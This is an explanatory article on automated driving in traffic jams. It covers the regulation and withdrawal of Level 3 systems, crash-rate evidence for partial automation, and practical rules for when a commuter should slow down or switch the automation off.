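Lanes in a jam also rarely all move at the same speed. If a driver's lane is doing 20 km/h and the next one 60 km/h, a car 40 m behind in that lane will draw level in 3.6 seconds. A system that changes lanes automatically has to judge this correctly. In Engadget's *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system*, a reviewer tried a pre-release hands-free system in thick traffic near San Francisco, with lanes moving at various speeds. The automatic lane changes generally worked, but once the car failed to detect a vehicle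 approaching fast in the left lane and tried to move into its path, and the reviewer grabbed the wheel. One drive can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a driver in dense traffic may have to watch for her own car cutting in front of others.

### Why Level 3 began in traffic jams

With conditional automation (Level 3), the car has to keep driving itself until the driver is back in control, which is much easier at low speed. If the driver needs ten seconds, the car covers 167 m at 60 km/h and 361 m at 130 km/h. If the driver doesn't respond, the car has to stop by itself. Braking firmly at 4 m/s², it needs about 35 m to stop from 60 km/h and 163 m from 130 km/h, so its sensors have to reach much further ahead at the higher speed. Stopping in a lane is also less dangerous when the traffic behind is already crawling.

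UN Regulation 157, which countries adopted in June 2020, was the first binding international regulation on Level 3 automation, according to Future Transport-News' *UN regulation increases automated driving speed limit to 130km/h*. It covers Automated Lane Keeping Systems, which steer and control speed for extended periods without further commands from the driver. Under the text published by UNECE, the UN body responsible for the regulation, the activated system is "in primary control of the vehicle". The text describes the regulation as a first step.

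The original limit was 60 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. Germany proposed raising it to 130 km/h and allowing automatic lane changes. Most countries that spoke were fairly supportive, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. Switzerland objected to the higher speed because it was still revising its traffic law around the 60 km/h limit. The change took effect in January 2023 in countries that chose to apply it, according to *United Nations will allow automated cars to manoeuvre at higher speeds* (2022), by the motorcyclists' federation FEMA.

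Carmakers could therefore seek approval for 130 km/h, but none of the three that pioneered Level 3 has sold a car that does it.

### What is still on sale

By late 2026, Honda, Mercedes-Benz and BMW had stopped offering Level 3 in their current models, and the Level 3 cars approved in China were running in pilot fleets.

| System | Where | Traffic and top speed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
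| Honda Traffic Jam Pilot | Japan | Motorway jams | Ended after 100 cars in 2021 |
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | Germany | Motorways, 60 km/h, later 95 km/h | Absent from the updated S-Class and EQS |
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | California and Nevada | Approved freeways, 40 mph (64 km/h) | Withdrawn |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | Germany | Motorways, 60 km/h | Dropped with the 2026 update of the 7 Series |
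| Changan saloon | Chongqing | Congested expressways, 50 km/h | Pilot fleet |
| Arcfox Alpha S | Beijing | Designated expressways, 80 km/h | Pilot fleet |

Honda was first, but it built only 100 Legend saloons with Traffic Jam Pilot in 2021, ended production of the Legend that year and put the system in no other model, according to Kolesa.ru's *Автопилоту Mercedes-Benz разрешили разгоняться до 95 км/ч, следующая цель — 130 км/ч*.

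Mercedes-Benz went further with Drive Pilot, which went on sale in Germany in May 2022, and its experience shows the weakness of a product that works only in jams. In the United States, Drive Pilot needed heavy traffic, daylight and clear weather, and it couldn't operate in roadworks, according to Thubron's *Mercedes-Benz becomes first automaker to sell Level 3 autonomous vehicles*. American owners paid $2,500 a year for it, but a commuter stuck in a jam on a clear winter evening couldn't use it because it was dark.

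In January 2026 Mercedes-Benz left the system out of the updated S-Class. According to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*, the company cited lukewarm demand and high production costs. Supply was also a problem. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that Mercedes-Benz had ended its contract with Luminar, which made the car's lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Jörg Burzer, the technology chief at Mercedes-Benz, has since said that the company moved too early.

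BMW charged €6,000 for Personal Pilot L3 and withdrew it after about two years, citing limited customer benefit and a lack of demand, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. S&P Global adds that buyers were disappointed because the system regularly deactivated. Since it only works up to 60 km/h, the driver has to put down her book and take over every time the jam loosens, and the traffic may stop again a few minutes later.

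A poor safety record is not among these explanations, but that doesn't show the record was good, because companies rarely cite crashes when they end an option and very few cars had the system.

Both German companies have turned to more capable partial automation, which covers far more of a journey but requires the driver to watch throughout. Accounts differ on what Mercedes-Benz will do next. Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* reports that the company will skip Level 3 in favour of Level 4, which Burzer expects in production cars only after 2030. Auto.cz reports that the company still talks of a Level 3 version for speeds up to 130 km/h in the coming years, but has given no date. Auto.cz is probably the better guide because its account is more detailed and cites statements from June and October.

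China is cautiously moving the other way. On 15 December 2025, its industry ministry approved two Level 3 models for public roads, one for congestion and one for faster traffic. Each drives itself in a single lane on named roads. A Changan manager said in the People's Daily article *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving* that private buyers couldn't drive them yet but could book rides.

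Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that the Arcfox fleet had covered more than 150,000 km by 16 October 2026 and was recording difficult situations such as cut-ins and changes in traffic flow. The ministry was working on a second batch of approvals that month, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026).

BYD announced on 2 December that it could now test Level 3 at up to 120 km/h, but a permit to test is not approval to sell. One of its executives had said in October that commercial use might come in 2028, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026).

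### What the driver still has to do

When Level 3 automation is active, the system is supposed to detect stopped vehicles, and the driver may be reading. She must respond if it issues a takeover request or if something is plainly wrong.

Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed this since 21 June 2017. Section 1b lets the driver turn away from the traffic and the controls, provided she stays alert enough to take over. She must do so without delay in two situations:

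- The system asks her to.
- She recognises, or obvious circumstances should make her recognise, that the conditions for using the system as intended no longer hold.

According to a paper from the Bundestag, the German parliament, "without delay" means without culpable hesitation, and whether a driver met that standard depends on the case. There is no fixed number of seconds. The reinsurer Gen Re points out that whoever activates the system is still legally the driver, with the responsibility that entails, even while the car steers.

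The second duty is harder to define. A driver watching a film needn't notice a car drifting two lanes away, but she can hardly ignore a burst tyre or a sudden snowstorm. Many faults fall in between, and something obvious to a person watching the road may not be obvious to someone the law allows to look away. According to a Bundestag document, the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, complained that the bill shifted the remaining risks heavily onto the driver.

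Chinese officials describe the duty in similar terms. Drivers in the pilot cars may look away briefly but may not close their eyes for long, leave the seat or undo the belt. According to City News Service's *A Big Leap in Chinese Autonomous Driving Has Arrived, With Caveats*, if the system is active in a crash, the carmaker bears the main responsibility and the driver is liable only for failing to respond to a request. The same article calls these rules a framework with many details missing, including how a driver could prove that the system failed, since the carmaker holds the data.

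### What crash rates show

Ideally, researchers would compare crashes per kilometre in jams with the automation on and off. But the existing studies compare cars that have the equipment with cars that don't, whether or not the driver was using it.

In 2021, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, compared insurance claims for cars with different driver-assistance features. In Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019, forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking were associated with 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Rogues that also had adaptive cruise control (ACC) or Nissan's partial automation showed no further reduction. In BMW and Mini cars from 2013 to 2017, warning and emergency braking were associated with 13% fewer claims, or 25% fewer when the cars also had ACC. Adding partial automation brought no significant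 further reduction.

These insurance claims come from all kinds of roads. IIHS (2024) points out that the many claims for low-speed collisions on other roads could mask a benefit on motorways.

Cicchino, a researcher at IIHS, looked for such a hidden benefit in a 2025 journal study. She counted police-reported crashes of the same models in 17 states from 2013 to 2022, including only the types that partial automation might prevent, which were running into the vehicle ahead and drifting out of the lane. She divided the crash counts by miles driven, estimated from odometer readings, and adjusted for state, model year and the driver's age and sex. The table compares Rogues that had partial automation with Rogues that had only the relevant crash-avoidance system.

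| Crash type | Road | Difference in crash rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | Motorway | 26% lower | 45% lower to no difference |
| Rear-end | Speed limit of 35 mph or less | 43% lower | 59% to 20% lower |
| Lane departure | Motorway | 25% lower | 44% lower to no difference |
| Lane departure | Speed limit of 35 mph or less | 31% lower | 49% to 7% lower |

Much of the apparent benefit of partial automation on motorways probably comes from something else about these cars or their owners. The differences were at least as large on slow local roads, where drivers seldom use partial automation and where Nissan's lane centring works only behind another vehicle.

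Better headlights are one possible explanation for the difference in lane departures on motorways. The Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have them, and the difference was largest in poor light. Buyers who pay extra for partial automation may also drive differently, or drive more of their miles on motorways, but the odometer readings don't record the type of road.

BMWs with ACC, for example, also had better emergency braking than those without it. It used a camera as well as radar, and on some models it worked at higher speeds. Cicchino couldn't tell whether any drop in rear-end crashes came from the automation or from the better emergency braking, so she left those crashes out. BMW's lane-departure crash rate was 11% lower with partial automation than with lane-departure prevention alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

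Low use makes any effect on crashes hard to detect. In one trial that Cicchino cites, drivers had Volvo's system on for an average of 8% to 20% of their motorway miles, depending on the version, and individuals ranged from 0.2% to 65%. If a system prevented a fifth of the relevant crashes while it was on, and drivers used it for a fifth of their miles, the overall rate would fall by only 4%. Cicchino's data included 69 motorway lane departures by Rogues with partial automation, and chance alone could move a count of that size by about 24% in either direction.

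The study shows no convincing benefit from partial automation beyond that of crash-avoidance systems, but it covered early designs that both companies have since replaced, and it doesn't show that partial automation is useless. Cicchino reviews two studies of General Motors' Super Cruise, which had slightly different results. One found no meaningful difference in motorway crash risk between cars with and without it. The other found that hard braking was less likely with Super Cruise on than in manual driving under similar conditions.

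None of this work isolates congested traffic. HLDI's data don't include the type of road. Cicchino defines slow roads by their low speed limits, and most are local streets, so a crash in a motorway jam is grouped with motorway crashes at 75 mph. If partial automation prevented minor collisions in jams but caused serious crashes in fast traffic, or the reverse, these results could hide both effects.

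### Manufacturers' mileage claims

Carmakers sometimes make a simpler comparison of how far their cars travel between crashes with the automation on and off. Tesla has published such figures for Autopilot. But drivers use automation mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer anyway.

In this invented example, the automation has no effect on safety at all:

| | Motorway | Other roads | All roads |
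|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million miles, automation on or off | 0.5 | 1.5 | |
| Share of miles with automation on | 90% | 10% | |
| Share of miles with automation off | 30% | 70% | |
| Overall rate with automation on | | | 0.6 |
| Overall rate with automation off | | | 1.2 |

The company could truthfully advertise half as many crashes per mile. According to Cicchino, Noah Goodall adjusted Tesla's published figures for the amount of motorway driving and concluded in a 2024 paper that the crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported.

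A fair comparison of crashes has to adjust for road type and for drivers' habit of taking over when things get difficult, include crashes shortly after a takeover, and use cars of similar age with the same emergency braking. The definition of a crash also matters in jams, because a company that counts only crashes that set off an airbag will miss many of the low-speed collisions drivers are most likely to have there.

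BMW made a broader claim for its Level 3 system at launch, saying in *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* that it "helps improve both comfort and safety". Testing the safety claim would take a lot of driving. Even if the Arcfox fleet had no crashes in its 150,000 km, that would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a crash rate higher than about one every 50,000 km. American drivers typically go several hundred thousand kilometres between police-recorded crashes.

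## When should a driver slow down or switch the automation off?

A driver should slow down or lengthen the gap when the automation is working but has little margin for error. She should switch it off before she reaches something it may not handle, such as a merge, roadworks or the end of a queue. Carmakers' manuals support much of this, though they give conflicting advice about heavy traffic. Other parts are inferred from crash investigations and braking calculations.

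### What the manuals advise

Deciding when to switch off plain cruise control is easy, because it holds a speed whatever the vehicle ahead does. Mopar's *Cruise Control Systems*, from the 2022 Wagoneer manual, advises against using it in heavy traffic or on winding roads.

Manufacturers disagree about where drivers should avoid using adaptive cruise control (ACC). In the manual for the 2026 Accord, Honda tells drivers not to use it on roads with frequent lane changes or continuous stop-and-go traffic. Volvo Cars' *Limitations for adaptive cruise control* rules out using it in city traffic, at junctions and on slip roads. Toyota's *Dynamic radar cruise control* lists motorway entrances and exits among the places to avoid, but not heavy traffic.

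Honda's advice is hard to follow because the Accord also has Traffic Jam Assist, which helps to centre the car in its lane in heavy traffic at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). According to Honda's *Traffic Jam Assist*, the feature works only when ACC and lane keeping are on. A driver who uses it in a stop-and-go jam must therefore also use ACC, which the manual warns against in such traffic.

History is probably part of the explanation. An early Honda manual said not to use ACC in heavy traffic. So did an older Toyota RAV4 manual, even for a version that worked at all speeds. Versions that don't work at all speeds are less suited to traffic jams, since on some Toyotas ACC stops keeping the gap below about 20 mph (30 km/h) and the driver has to brake.

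A 2009 Cadillac manual, copied on ManualsOnline, gives the clearest reason for the old warnings. ACC may not have time to slow the car enough to avoid a crash where vehicles may suddenly stop or enter the lane. The problem is the time available to slow down, not the number of vehicles, and it still applies to newer systems.

Jam assistance is also much better suited to a queue creeping along in one lane than to a packed motorway where drivers keep changing lanes at 80 km/h. This difference explains most of the disagreement in the advice, but not Honda's warning about stop-and-go traffic, since that is an ordinary jam.

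A driver can read the whole manual and still not learn about an important limit. NTSB found that Ford's manual for the Mach-E did not tell owners that ACC won't slow for a stationary vehicle when the car is travelling above 65 mph. Hands-free BlueCruise also keeps working in roadworks unless something else stops it, typically a closed or narrowed lane, so it may be available on a road that doesn't suit it.

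Official advice to drivers is more general. NHTSA tells Americans that they must still pay full attention when using driver assistance. The UK Highway Code tells drivers not to rely on systems such as motorway assist or let their concentration drop, and says they remain responsible for the car. It is more specific about gaps, recommending at least two seconds on fast roads and at least four in the wet. It allows a shorter gap in slow traffic if the driver can still stop safely.

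### A break-even sum

On safety grounds, supervised automation is worth using only if it leads to fewer crashes than driving by hand. A rough test is whether

(situations needing intervention per mile) × (share that would become crashes) × (chance the driver misses one) + (crashes per mile caused by taking over)

is lower than the crash rate per mile in manual driving.

AAA's drivers intervened once every 3.8 miles. Suppose that 1 in 100 of those situations would have ended in a crash if the driver had done nothing, and that people driving by hand crash once every 500,000 miles. Leaving aside crashes caused by taking over, the largest share the driver can miss is:

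(3.8 × 100) ÷ 500,000 = 0.00076, or about 1 in 1,300

The assumed crash rate for manual driving is close to the American average. NHTSA estimated about 6.14 million police-reported crashes in 2023, when Americans drove about 3.25 trillion miles. That is one crash per 530,000 miles, and using this rate tightens the limit to about 1 in 1,400. The table changes one assumption at a time from there.

| Assumption | Driver can miss at most |
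|---|---|
| One intervention per 3.8 miles, 1 in 100 would crash | 1 in 1,400 |
| 1 in 10 would crash | 1 in 14,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 would crash | 1 in 140 |
| Hands-on cars only (one intervention per 2.8 miles) | 1 in 1,900 |
| Hands-off cars only (one per 8.5 miles) | 1 in 620 |
| Failures to restart left out (one per 4.5 miles) | 1 in 1,200 |
| Manual crash rate for motorways (one per 1.38 million miles) | 1 in 3,600 |

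The motorway row is the fairer comparison for a commuter because AAA tested on freeways. It uses Cicchino's figures for American interstates, and congested motorways may have a different crash rate. The rates count crashes rather than vehicles. Many crashes involve two or more vehicles, so a driver is in a crash more often than the rates suggest, which would loosen every limit in the table somewhat.

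The share that would become crashes matters most, and nobody knows it. AAA's drivers stepped in before they could find out.

The chance of missing a situation has to be calculated over the dangerous ones alone. Suppose a driver meets 2,000 situations, 20 of which would end in a crash if she didn't act, and she misses only one, which is among those 20. Her overall miss rate is 1 in 2,000, which seems to pass the test, but she has crashed once in 7,600 miles. Cut-ins with very little room are the most likely to end in a crash and the hardest to catch, so an average over all situations can be badly misleading.

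In Victor's test-track experiments, 28% of drivers hit the object in front of them. If commuters missed that share of dangerous situations, the automation would break even only if such situations came up less than once every 148,000 miles, or in fewer than about 1 in 39,000 of the interventions that AAA recorded. Commuters may do much better than the drivers on the track, but they would have to do far better to miss only 1 in 1,400 dangerous situations.

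At AAA's rate of intervention, crashes caused by taking over would also use up the whole allowance if they happened once in every 140,000 takeovers.

The sum also leaves out crashes that would happen in either mode, such as when another driver runs into the back of her car. This is its largest omission, and it favours the automation. Leaving these crashes out of the automated side amounts to assuming that the automation prevents every crash she would have had driving by hand. If it prevents half of them, the limit becomes 1 in 2,800, and if it prevents a fifth, 1 in 7,000. The true limit may be smaller still, because the crash studies so far show no convincing benefit beyond that of emergency braking, which also works in manual driving.

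The sum also leaves out severity, so a scrape at 10 km/h counts as much as a crash at 100 km/h. This makes automation in a slow jam look worse than it is. The sum gives no weight to comfort either, which is the main reason many people use these systems.

The commuter can't use the sum to work out whether automation is safe on her road, because too many of the values are unknown, but she can use it to see what she can change. She can avoid places where the car often needs help, leave a longer gap or slow down so that each failure is less likely to end in a crash, and watch more closely.

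### Acting while there is time to brake gently

The time-margin rule is to act while there is still time to notice the problem, decide what to do and brake gently. Allow two seconds for noticing, deciding and getting the brakes to work, and then gentle braking at 2 m/s². If the vehicle ahead holds a constant speed, the latest time to collision (TTC) at which the driver can begin to respond is:

2 seconds + (closing speed in m/s ÷ 4)

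With emergency braking at 8 m/s², the divisor is 16 instead of 4.

| Closing speed | Latest start for gentle braking | Latest start for emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 3.3 s, or 16 m away | 2.3 s, or 12 m away |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 4.5 s, or 45 m away | 2.6 s, or 26 m away |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 7.0 s, or 140 m away | 3.3 s, or 65 m away |
| 27.8 m/s (100 km/h) | 8.9 s, or 248 m away | 3.7 s, or 104 m away |

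The last row describes a car approaching a stationary queue at 100 km/h. The driver should respond when the queue is about 250 m away, perhaps before her car begins to slow. If she waits to see whether it slows, she has about five seconds before even emergency braking is too late. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, she has only one second.

Two seconds is a modest allowance, because in the recordings that Wang and Zhou analysed, time to collision often kept falling for about a second after drivers took over. These distances also leave no space between the bumpers at the end, so they are minimums.

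When the gap is steady, TTC is undefined, and the headway setting determines how much time she has. Suppose she is following at 80 km/h and the vehicle ahead brakes to a stop at 4 m/s². Her car doesn't respond, and she starts braking two seconds after the other vehicle does. The table uses the four gap settings in the Accord manual.

| Headway setting | Gap at 80 km/h | Braking she needs |
|---|---|---|
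| 1.1 s | 25 m | 5.8 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 34 m | 4.8 m/s² |
| 2.1 s | 47 m | 3.8 m/s² |
| 2.9 s | 64 m | 3.0 m/s² |

Toyota's longest following-distance setting is about 60 m at 100 km/h, or 2.2 seconds, which meets the Highway Code's two-second rule. Its next longest is only 1.6 seconds. With a short setting, the driver depends on the car to react faster than she can.

Some cut-ins leave a gap of less than two seconds, whatever following distance the driver has set. In those cases, she can apply the rule only by easing off before the other car crosses the line, when its wheels start to drift towards her lane.

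The driver doesn't need to calculate any of this on the road. If she would have started braking by now in manual driving and the car hasn't, she should brake. The physics behind this is solid, but the two seconds and the gentle braking rate are judgements. The rule as a whole is an inference, and no trial has shown that it prevents crashes.

### Which response fits which situation

While the automation can handle the traffic, a longer following gap or a lower set speed is usually enough. If the road ahead may be too difficult for the automation, the driver should switch it off in advance. After several problems in a short time, the driver should leave it off.

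The best-supported rule is that drivers should take over when they approach a stopped vehicle. The NTSB's investigations show that cars using automation can hit stopped vehicles at motorway speed, and several makers warn of this risk. Land Rover states in *Adaptive Cruise Control* that its system won't react to vehicles that are stationary or moving below 6 mph (10 km/h). Volvo Cars tells drivers that its adaptive cruise control doesn't brake for slow or stationary vehicles. Both pages are undated and newer models may do better, so drivers should check their own manuals.

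Carmakers' instructions for merges and interchanges match what drivers do. Toyota tells drivers not to use adaptive cruise control (ACC) on motorway entrances and exits, and Honda's *About Traffic Jam Assist* tells them not to use that feature when entering an interchange, toll booth or service area.

| Situation | Response | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Headway below two seconds on a fast road | Choose a longer gap | Highway Code and braking arithmetic |
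| Frequent cut-ins that the car handles smoothly | Lengthen the gap, or move to a lane with less merging | Inference |
| Set speed well above the speed of traffic | Lower it | The Culver City crash, and inference |
| Next lane much slower or faster | Lower the set speed and watch for lane changes | Inference |
| Merge, slip road or interchange | Switch off beforehand | Instructions from Honda, Toyota and Volvo Cars |
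| Roadworks | Switch off beforehand | The Philadelphia crash, and makers' warnings about temporary markings |
| End of a queue, or a stopped or emergency vehicle | Brake early, which also switches it off | Crash investigations and makers' warnings |
| Hidden or confusing lane markings | Lengthen the gap, then switch off lane centring | Makers' warnings, and inference |
| Glare, fog, dust or heavy spray | Switch off ACC and lane centring | Makers' warnings and NHTSA's Tesla investigation |
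| Repeated warnings or interventions | Stay off | Instructions from Toyota, and the break-even sum |
| Confusion about the mode | Cancel everything and drive by hand | Inference |
| Tiredness | Stay off and stop for a rest | Inference |

Manufacturers' instructions are weaker evidence than they seem. Manufacturers know their own systems, but they have a legal reason to warn drivers about almost everything, and they seldom publish the tests behind their warnings.

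In a traffic jam, leaving a longer gap to the vehicle ahead may help the camera see the lane markings again. Honda lists a very short gap as one reason its camera may not see the lines, and Toyota's *LTA (Lane Tracing Assist)* mentions the same problem in traffic jams. If the steering still wanders, the driver can turn off lane centring and keep ACC on, as long as she remembers that she is now steering.

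In the Accord, steering assistance stops when the camera stops detecting the lane lines and resumes automatically when it detects them again. The driver can turn off the beep that signals this, but should leave it on in heavy traffic. A short press of the gap button changes the following distance, while holding it for a second switches to plain cruise control, which doesn't keep a gap from the car ahead. Honda blocks this switch while a speed is set, so the risk of switching by accident arises when the driver adjusts the gap before setting the speed.

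Toyota tells drivers not to use ACC when its approach warning sounds frequently, but doesn't define "frequently". The 2009 Cadillac manual similarly said the warning beep could mean that conditions were unsuitable for ACC. A workable rule is to switch the automation off after two interventions within five minutes, not counting failures to restart. At AAA's average of one intervention every 10.8 minutes, two or more would occur by chance in about 8% of five-minute periods. A driver following this rule will therefore sometimes switch off when nothing has changed, but she loses only a few minutes of convenience.

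### Objections to switching off

Switching the automation off more often creates more handovers, and at each one the driver may steer too far or mistake which mode the car is in. A planned handover on a clear stretch is probably much safer than a sudden one, but the risk is still a good reason to switch less often. Suppose the commuter passes six junctions, two minutes apart. She makes 12 changes if she switches off before each junction and on again afterwards, but only two if she stays off until she has passed the last. A reasonable habit is to switch the automation on only when she expects at least five clear minutes.

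Longer gaps invite more cut-ins. The Highway Code advises dropping back to restore the gap. If each car that cuts in delays her by two seconds, twenty of them add 40 seconds to the trip. If a longer gap doubles the number of cut-ins, the share that would end in a crash has to fall by more than half for the longer gap to reduce crashes. The braking arithmetic suggests that it could, but AAA's data can't confirm it. If other drivers fill the gap so quickly that she never has it, changing lanes will probably help more than pressing the button again.

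The objection about tired drivers is stronger, because at the end of a long day a car that brakes on time may well do better than a person who doesn't. That makes the advice to keep the automation off when tired one of the weakest rules in the table. But a driver who is too sleepy to drive is also too sleepy to supervise the automation. The Highway Code tells sleepy drivers to stop in a safe place, which doesn't include the hard shoulder of a motorway. Until she reaches one, the best compromise may be to use ACC with a long gap and steer the car herself. ACC can brake if she doesn't, and steering keeps her occupied. This is a guess, and it applies only to the few minutes before she stops.

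### Disengaging with someone close behind

With a driver close behind, the aim is to regain control without slowing suddenly. If the road ahead is clear, the commuter can do it in stages:

1. Check the mirror and take a firm hold of the wheel.
2. Lower the set speed a little at a time. In the Accord, each press takes off about 1 mph, and holding the switch takes off about 5 mph.
3. Press the accelerator just enough to hold the current speed, then press the cancel button.
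4. Ease off the accelerator and move the foot to the brake pedal.
5. Check that the display shows the automation as off or on standby.

If the driver skips the third step, the car starts to coast as soon as she cancels the automation, and some electric cars slow down sharply when nobody is pressing the accelerator. She should press the accelerator only briefly, because Honda's system gives no warning about the vehicle ahead while her foot is on it, and Toyota's may not either.

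A driver who has to slow down soon can touch the brake lightly first. This usually cancels the automation and turns on the brake lights before the car slows much. Suppose another driver is 10 m behind and takes 1.5 seconds to react while she slows by 20 km/h. If she brakes at 1 m/s², the driver behind has to brake at about 0.9 m/s² to avoid hitting her. If she brakes at 3 m/s², the driver behind has to brake at about 2.3 m/s².

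A driver should brake hard as soon as something ahead requires it, even with another car close behind, because the danger ahead is certain and the driver behind may still react in time. A longer gap ahead makes hard braking less likely to be necessary, so a driver who is being followed closely has reason to lengthen it.

In Toyotas with a brake-hold function, pressing the brake pedal doesn't cancel adaptive cruise control (ACC) once the system has stopped the car, so the driver has to press the cancel button. Honda warns drivers never to get out while ACC is holding the car still, because it could start moving.

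### One commute

The commuter joins the motorway at 7:30 on a dry winter morning. Her car has hands-on partial automation that works at all speeds. She merges by hand, and because there are two more junctions in the next few minutes, she leaves the automation off until she has passed them.

By 7:36 the traffic is dense but steady at 90 km/h, the markings are clear, and the next junction is several minutes away. She switches on ACC and lane centring. She sets 95 km/h instead of her usual 100, so that the car will accelerate less if the lane ahead empties, and chooses a 2.1-second headway, a gap of about 52 m at the current speed.

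At 7:39 a car moves in 20 m ahead at her speed. Her car slows slightly and the gap begins to grow, so she leaves the automation on and keeps her foot near the brake. Within two minutes, three more drivers heading for an exit do the same. The automation handles each one, but with less margin each time, so she checks her mirrors and moves one lane away from the exit traffic.

At 7:43 the driver sees a sign for roadworks in 800 m, which she will reach in 32 seconds. With a van close behind, she lowers the set speed in steps, presses the accelerator enough to hold that speed, and then cancels the automation. The roadworks end at 7:50, but there is a junction two minutes further on, so she keeps driving by hand and switches the automation back on at 7:53.

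Three minutes later she sees brake lights several vehicles ahead and hazard lights beyond them. She is about 300 m away, and at 90 km/h the time-margin rule requires her to respond at least 206 m before a stationary queue. She touches the brake, which ends the automation and alerts the driver behind, then slows gently without waiting to see whether the car would slow by itself.

At 7:58 she is in a queue moving at about 15 km/h. The drivers behind her have slowed down too, and a mistake at this speed would probably do little damage, so she switches the automation back on. She sets a new speed of 40 km/h, because pressing resume would restore the earlier setting of 95 km/h.

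Around 8:05, with lorries on both sides and a van hiding the road markings, the steering pulls to the right. The driver corrects it and increases the gap to the van. When the steering pulls again, she turns off lane centring but keeps adaptive cruise control (ACC) on. At 8:09 a car squeezes in ahead of her and ACC brakes later than she would like, so she brakes herself and then resumes ACC. When the same thing happens at 8:12, she leaves ACC off.

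The jam clears at 8:14 and the traffic speeds up to 80 km/h. She would like to use the automation again, but she is now driving towards a low sun and her exit is four minutes away, so she drives the rest by hand.

She leaves the motorway at 8:18, having used ACC for 24 of the 48 minutes. She could just as reasonably have kept it off from the roadworks to the queue, with three fewer minutes of assistance and two fewer handovers.
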